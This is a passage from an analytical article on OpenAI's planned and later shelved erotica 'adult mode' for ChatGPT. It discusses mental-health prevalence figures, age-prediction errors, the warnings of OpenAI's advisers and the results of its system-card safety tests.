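He may be right, but yearly and weekly rates are not comparable. A yearly survey counts everyone affected at any point in the year. If 5% of people had suicidal thoughts during a year and each had them in only one week, the average weekly rate would be about 0.1%. If the thoughts lasted ten weeks, it would be about 1%. The surveys also use direct questions about people's thoughts, while OpenAI counted users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent in a chat. OpenAI's figure therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT's users are better or worse off than other people, or whether ChatGPT made any of them ill.

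Adler's request for past figures partly solves this problem, because the rate of mental illness in the general population usually changes slowly. If signs of psychosis among ChatGPT's users doubled in the month after a new model came out, that would be a reason to investigate the model, whatever the normal level was. It would not prove that the model was the cause, since the mix of users might also have changed.

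Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that is right 99% of the time would find 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it would also flag almost 10,000 who are healthy. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so false alarms could account for a good part of the 0.07%, though missed cases could also make the true figure higher. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any single number but a weaker reason to withhold a series, because a detector that makes the same mistakes every month can still pick up a large change.

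That depends on the detector staying the same, but OpenAI warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones" because its tools would keep changing. The paper for Georgetown Law criticised this and the lack of a detailed method or a commitment to regular updates. It also questioned why OpenAI had chosen these three problems and left out others, such as substance abuse.

Better tools are worth having even if they make new figures hard to compare with old ones, but OpenAI could have both. When it created its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, it also ran them on the August model, as the OpenAI addendum explains. It could similarly measure prevalence by running its current detector on older conversations that it still holds. Or, whenever it changed its method, it could publish one period's figures under both the old method and the new. OpenAI promised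 to add the new tests to its standard pre-release checks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*, for GPT-5.1, confirms that it did. Those checks measure how a model answers test conversations, so they cannot show how many real users are in distress.

Adler's argument is weakest on erotica itself, because he offered no direct evidence that sexual conversations with a chatbot make distress worse. He relied on his experience from 2021 and on psychiatrists he had interviewed, who told him that chatbots can worsen delusions and intensify crises. That is a reason to study the question before a launch, but someone who thinks adults should be free to read what they like unless harm is proven could reasonably say that he had not proven it. His best answer is that Altman had tied the new freedom to progress on mental health, and so owed the public evidence of that progress. This works well against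 Altman but has less force against people who never thought erotica should depend on mental-health data.

Overall rates in the quarterly reports Adler proposed would also not show whether erotica harms users, because they would combine sexual conversations with everything else people do with ChatGPT. Even if OpenAI reported on those conversations separately, erotica could look harmful when it was not, because lonely or unwell people might be more likely to seek it out. A better test would be to open adult mode first to a randomly chosen group of the verified adults who wanted it, and compare their well-being over several months with that of those still waiting.

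## Responses, delays and the shelving of the plan, November 2025 to December 2026

Advocates and ethicists took up Adler's op-ed within days, mostly to support their own arguments. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, used it to argue for binding law. In *OpenAI's plans for "erotica" proves why trust isn't enough*, the center called AI's biggest problem structural rather than technical and proposed extending product liability to AI, which would let people sue the maker of a harmful chatbot as they can sue the maker of a dangerous car or medicine.

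Adler had also thought that laws might be necessary, but his main remedy was regular transparency reports. These would show trends among all users, but not what had happened to any one of them. In a lawsuit, a court examines one person's case, and the transcripts may show exactly what the chatbot wrote and when. A lawsuit might therefore succeed even where figures for all users are ambiguous, but it usually comes after someone has been hurt.

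Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, used Adler's work to question how far the public can rely on companies' disclosures about themselves. She cited his earlier warning about flattering disclosures alongside OpenAI's claim to have cut undesired responses by 65–80%. She also noted OpenAI's statement that, by May 2025, ChatGPT was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Such a shift in who uses ChatGPT could make the trends that Adler wanted OpenAI to publish harder to interpret.

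*New York Times Op-Ed Reveals Risks of X-Rated AI* (2025), published by the anti-pornography group Fight the New Drug, opposed AI erotica as such, whereas Adler did not object to erotica in itself. It called AI erotica "personalized pornography that talks back" and presented Adler as warning that it could "amplify the same harms already seen with mainstream porn". Much of the research it cited concerns teenagers who watch pornography, which is weak evidence about adults who read sexual fiction written by a chatbot. Good enough figures from OpenAI might have satisfied Adler, but probably not Fight the New Drug.

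### Age prediction

OpenAI missed Altman's December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In January, OpenAI announced that minors would automatically get a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Its software predicts users' ages from signs such as the account's age, hours of activity and conversation topics.

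Press reports suggested that the software made many mistakes in OpenAI's internal tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, The Wall Street Journal reported that the software had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Next Web gave an error rate of about 10% and took this to mean that the software could misclassify one user in ten.

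These figures may measure different things. An overall error rate includes adults whom the software treats as minors, which is annoying but not dangerous. The Journal's figure covers only the dangerous mistake, treating minors as adults. At that rate, 120,000 of every million minors on ChatGPT would get the adult version. OpenAI could reduce that number by having the software treat more doubtful cases as minors, but then more adults would have to prove their age.

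How much this mattered for erotica depends on what Altman meant by "verified adults". If everyone who wanted erotica had to show an identity document, a wrong guess by the software would not alone have given a teenager access. But The Next Web reported that OpenAI was relying on age prediction rather than hard identity checks. If so, a 12% error rate was a good reason to delay.

Outside testers found a similar weakness later in the year. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that it switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch with more than 4,000 prompts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s.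 Testers registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of these accounts switched to the teen version, even when the tester wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

Real teenagers may be easier to detect than testers, since the software also analyzes habits that a tester may not imitate well. The institute's summary also does not give a general error rate. Still, a user's statement that they are 13 is about as clear a sign of age as the software could get.

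The institute also found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. A teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult therefore loses the extra protections for minors but is still subject to the general restrictions on erotica. Adult mode would have removed those restrictions for accounts that OpenAI accepted as adult, so misclassifying a teenager would have had worse consequences.

### The advisers' warnings

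In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council of outside well-being experts it had promised to consult, and all eight members opposed the plan, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises two of their objections: AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence, and minors would inevitably get around the age checks. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

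The council's first objection is close to Adler's. It carries some weight because OpenAI had picked the members itself, and they included specialists in psychology and cognitive neuroscience, as NDTV reported. None of them had Adler's history of publicly criticizing the company. But the reported warnings are based on cases of attachment in general. Like Adler's op-ed, they offer no evidence that sexual conversations worsen attachment or distress more than other intimate conversations do.

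OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the meeting. Engadget reported that the planned version would have produced text but no pornographic audio, images or video. This would have avoided some of the dangers of sexual deepfakes, but it would not have addressed the advisers' main worry, since people had become attached to ChatGPT through text.

### From delay to indefinite hold

In early March OpenAI delayed the launch a second time to concentrate on work it considered more important, Android Authority reported. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by NDTV, put more emphasis on internal debates, unresolved technical problems and the advisers' concerns. These explanations are compatible, since a feature that is hard to finish and unpopular inside the company is an obvious one to postpone when other work is waiting.

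Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would not decide on the product until it had done long-term research on how explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people. When AFP asked for more information, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

This explanation is hard to reconcile with Altman's confidence in October 2025 that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental-health issues. Five months later, the company wanted to study emotional attachment first. This is much closer to Adler's position, but he had asked for published evidence, and OpenAI had only stated an intention to do research. It gave no timeline for a release.

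Anonymous sources gave the Financial Times other reasons. Some employees doubted that a sexual chatbot, known internally as "Citron mode", fitted OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

OpenAI also had technical problems. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and teaching them to produce it reliably was harder than expected. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out, The Next Web reported. AI Dungeon had much the same trouble in 2021. OpenAI's filters had improved a great deal since then, but the company had apparently not solved the problem of telling acceptable sexual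 content from harmful content, which it had given as its reason for the original ban.

In the same week, OpenAI also announced the end of Sora, its AI video app, and AFP wrote that the company was trying to shed what its executives called peripheral projects. This makes the commercial explanation believable, but the research explanation may also be true. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, especially since the accounts of staff and investor opposition come from anonymous sources whose interests are unknown.

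OpenAI also faced pressure from at least eight lawsuits over deaths to which ChatGPT had allegedly contributed. That same week, it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. The Next Web argued that lawsuits, investors and internal dissent were starting to correct the company's behavior. If so, that would lend some support to the Center for Humane Technology's case for liability, but no reported statement from OpenAI links the lawsuits to the decision on erotica.

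Even less evidence connects the decision with Adler. Neither AFP nor The Next Web mentions his op-ed, and no account so far shows that it caused the reversal. OpenAI's staff and advisers may have read it, but they had ample reason to reach similar conclusions without it.

Adult mode was still on hold in September 2026, when *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that it had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. OpenAI had apparently not announced a date by early December.

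OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a report on safety tests) released with a ChatGPT update on 6 August, shows that the company was still blocking erotica for adults. On difficult test conversations, the share of replies free of banned sexual content fell from 97.0% for the June model to 91.4% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that it therefore relied on an additional safeguard outside the model to stop "graphic erotic content" from reaching users.

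### What OpenAI has disclosed since the op-ed

Adler had asked OpenAI to publish the same mental-health figures at regular intervals. OpenAI has since published a good deal about how its models behave in tests, but much less about its users' mental health.

The August card includes tests of long conversations, which OpenAI's October 2025 figures had only partly covered. In these tests, a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so the conversation can develop in different directions. OpenAI measures the share of all the model's replies that comply with its policies, instead of judging only the last one. These tests better imitate a conversation like Allan Brooks's.

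| Share of replies that complied with policy | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The August model did worse than the June one on all three tests, but OpenAI found only the decline on the self-harm test statistically significant. The share of replies that broke the rules on that test rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, still well below the 18.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in experiments with live traffic and would investigate the discrepancy. It published no rates from those experiments, so the public again could not check its claim.

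A high score for single replies can also mislead about what a heavy user may experience, because each reply in a long conversation is another chance to go wrong. If 96.1% of replies comply and failures are independent of each other, about 55% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply (1 − 0.961^20). Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that share, and the tests use deliberately difficult users.

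OpenAI runs several older models through the current tests and lists their scores in the same table as the new model's. This gives readers a short but consistent series, which is useful because the company warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

Not every new product improved. In the card for its GPT-Live voice models, released in July 2026, OpenAI reported that the main model scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for its predecessor, while its mental-health score stayed at 0.90. OpenAI called the fall slight, but it is more worrying than it looks because the company had built the test around the older voice models' failures, which should have favoured the new one.

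OpenAI has kept up this kind of testing. In September it wrote that its GPT-6 Astra model applied the limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. The cards it published in October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both have sections on mental health and on users under 18. OpenAI now reports on these subjects often, though it does so when it launches products and not at the fixed intervals Adler had in mind.

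OpenAI has also made it easier for others to check its models. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), it released an open set of tests developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. The tests cover everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Anyone can run them on any company's models, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI evaluates its own models. However, OpenAI still chose what counts as a good answer, and developers can train their models to do well on a public test.

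The research group Transluce provided a more independent check in August 2026. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from several companies, released between May 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, which Transluce used to make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis. This is the best outside evidence that Altman's claim of progress had some basis, but because the study covers many models and most of the following year, it cannot show that OpenAI had done enough by October 2025.

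Transluce also found that models still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The finding is relevant to adult mode, although Transluce did not test erotica, because sexual chats often take the form of roleplay. Adult mode would probably have led to more conversations in which a model has to distinguish a character's despair from the user's own.

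None of these tests measures how many users are in trouble. OpenAI publishes transparency reports, but its *Deployment safety* page describes them as covering data requests, content moderation and child safety, with no mention of mental health. The August card also has no estimate of how common these problems are. ChatGPT has grown from 800 million weekly users to more than a billion. At the October 2025 rates, a billion users would include about 700,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of emotional reliance.
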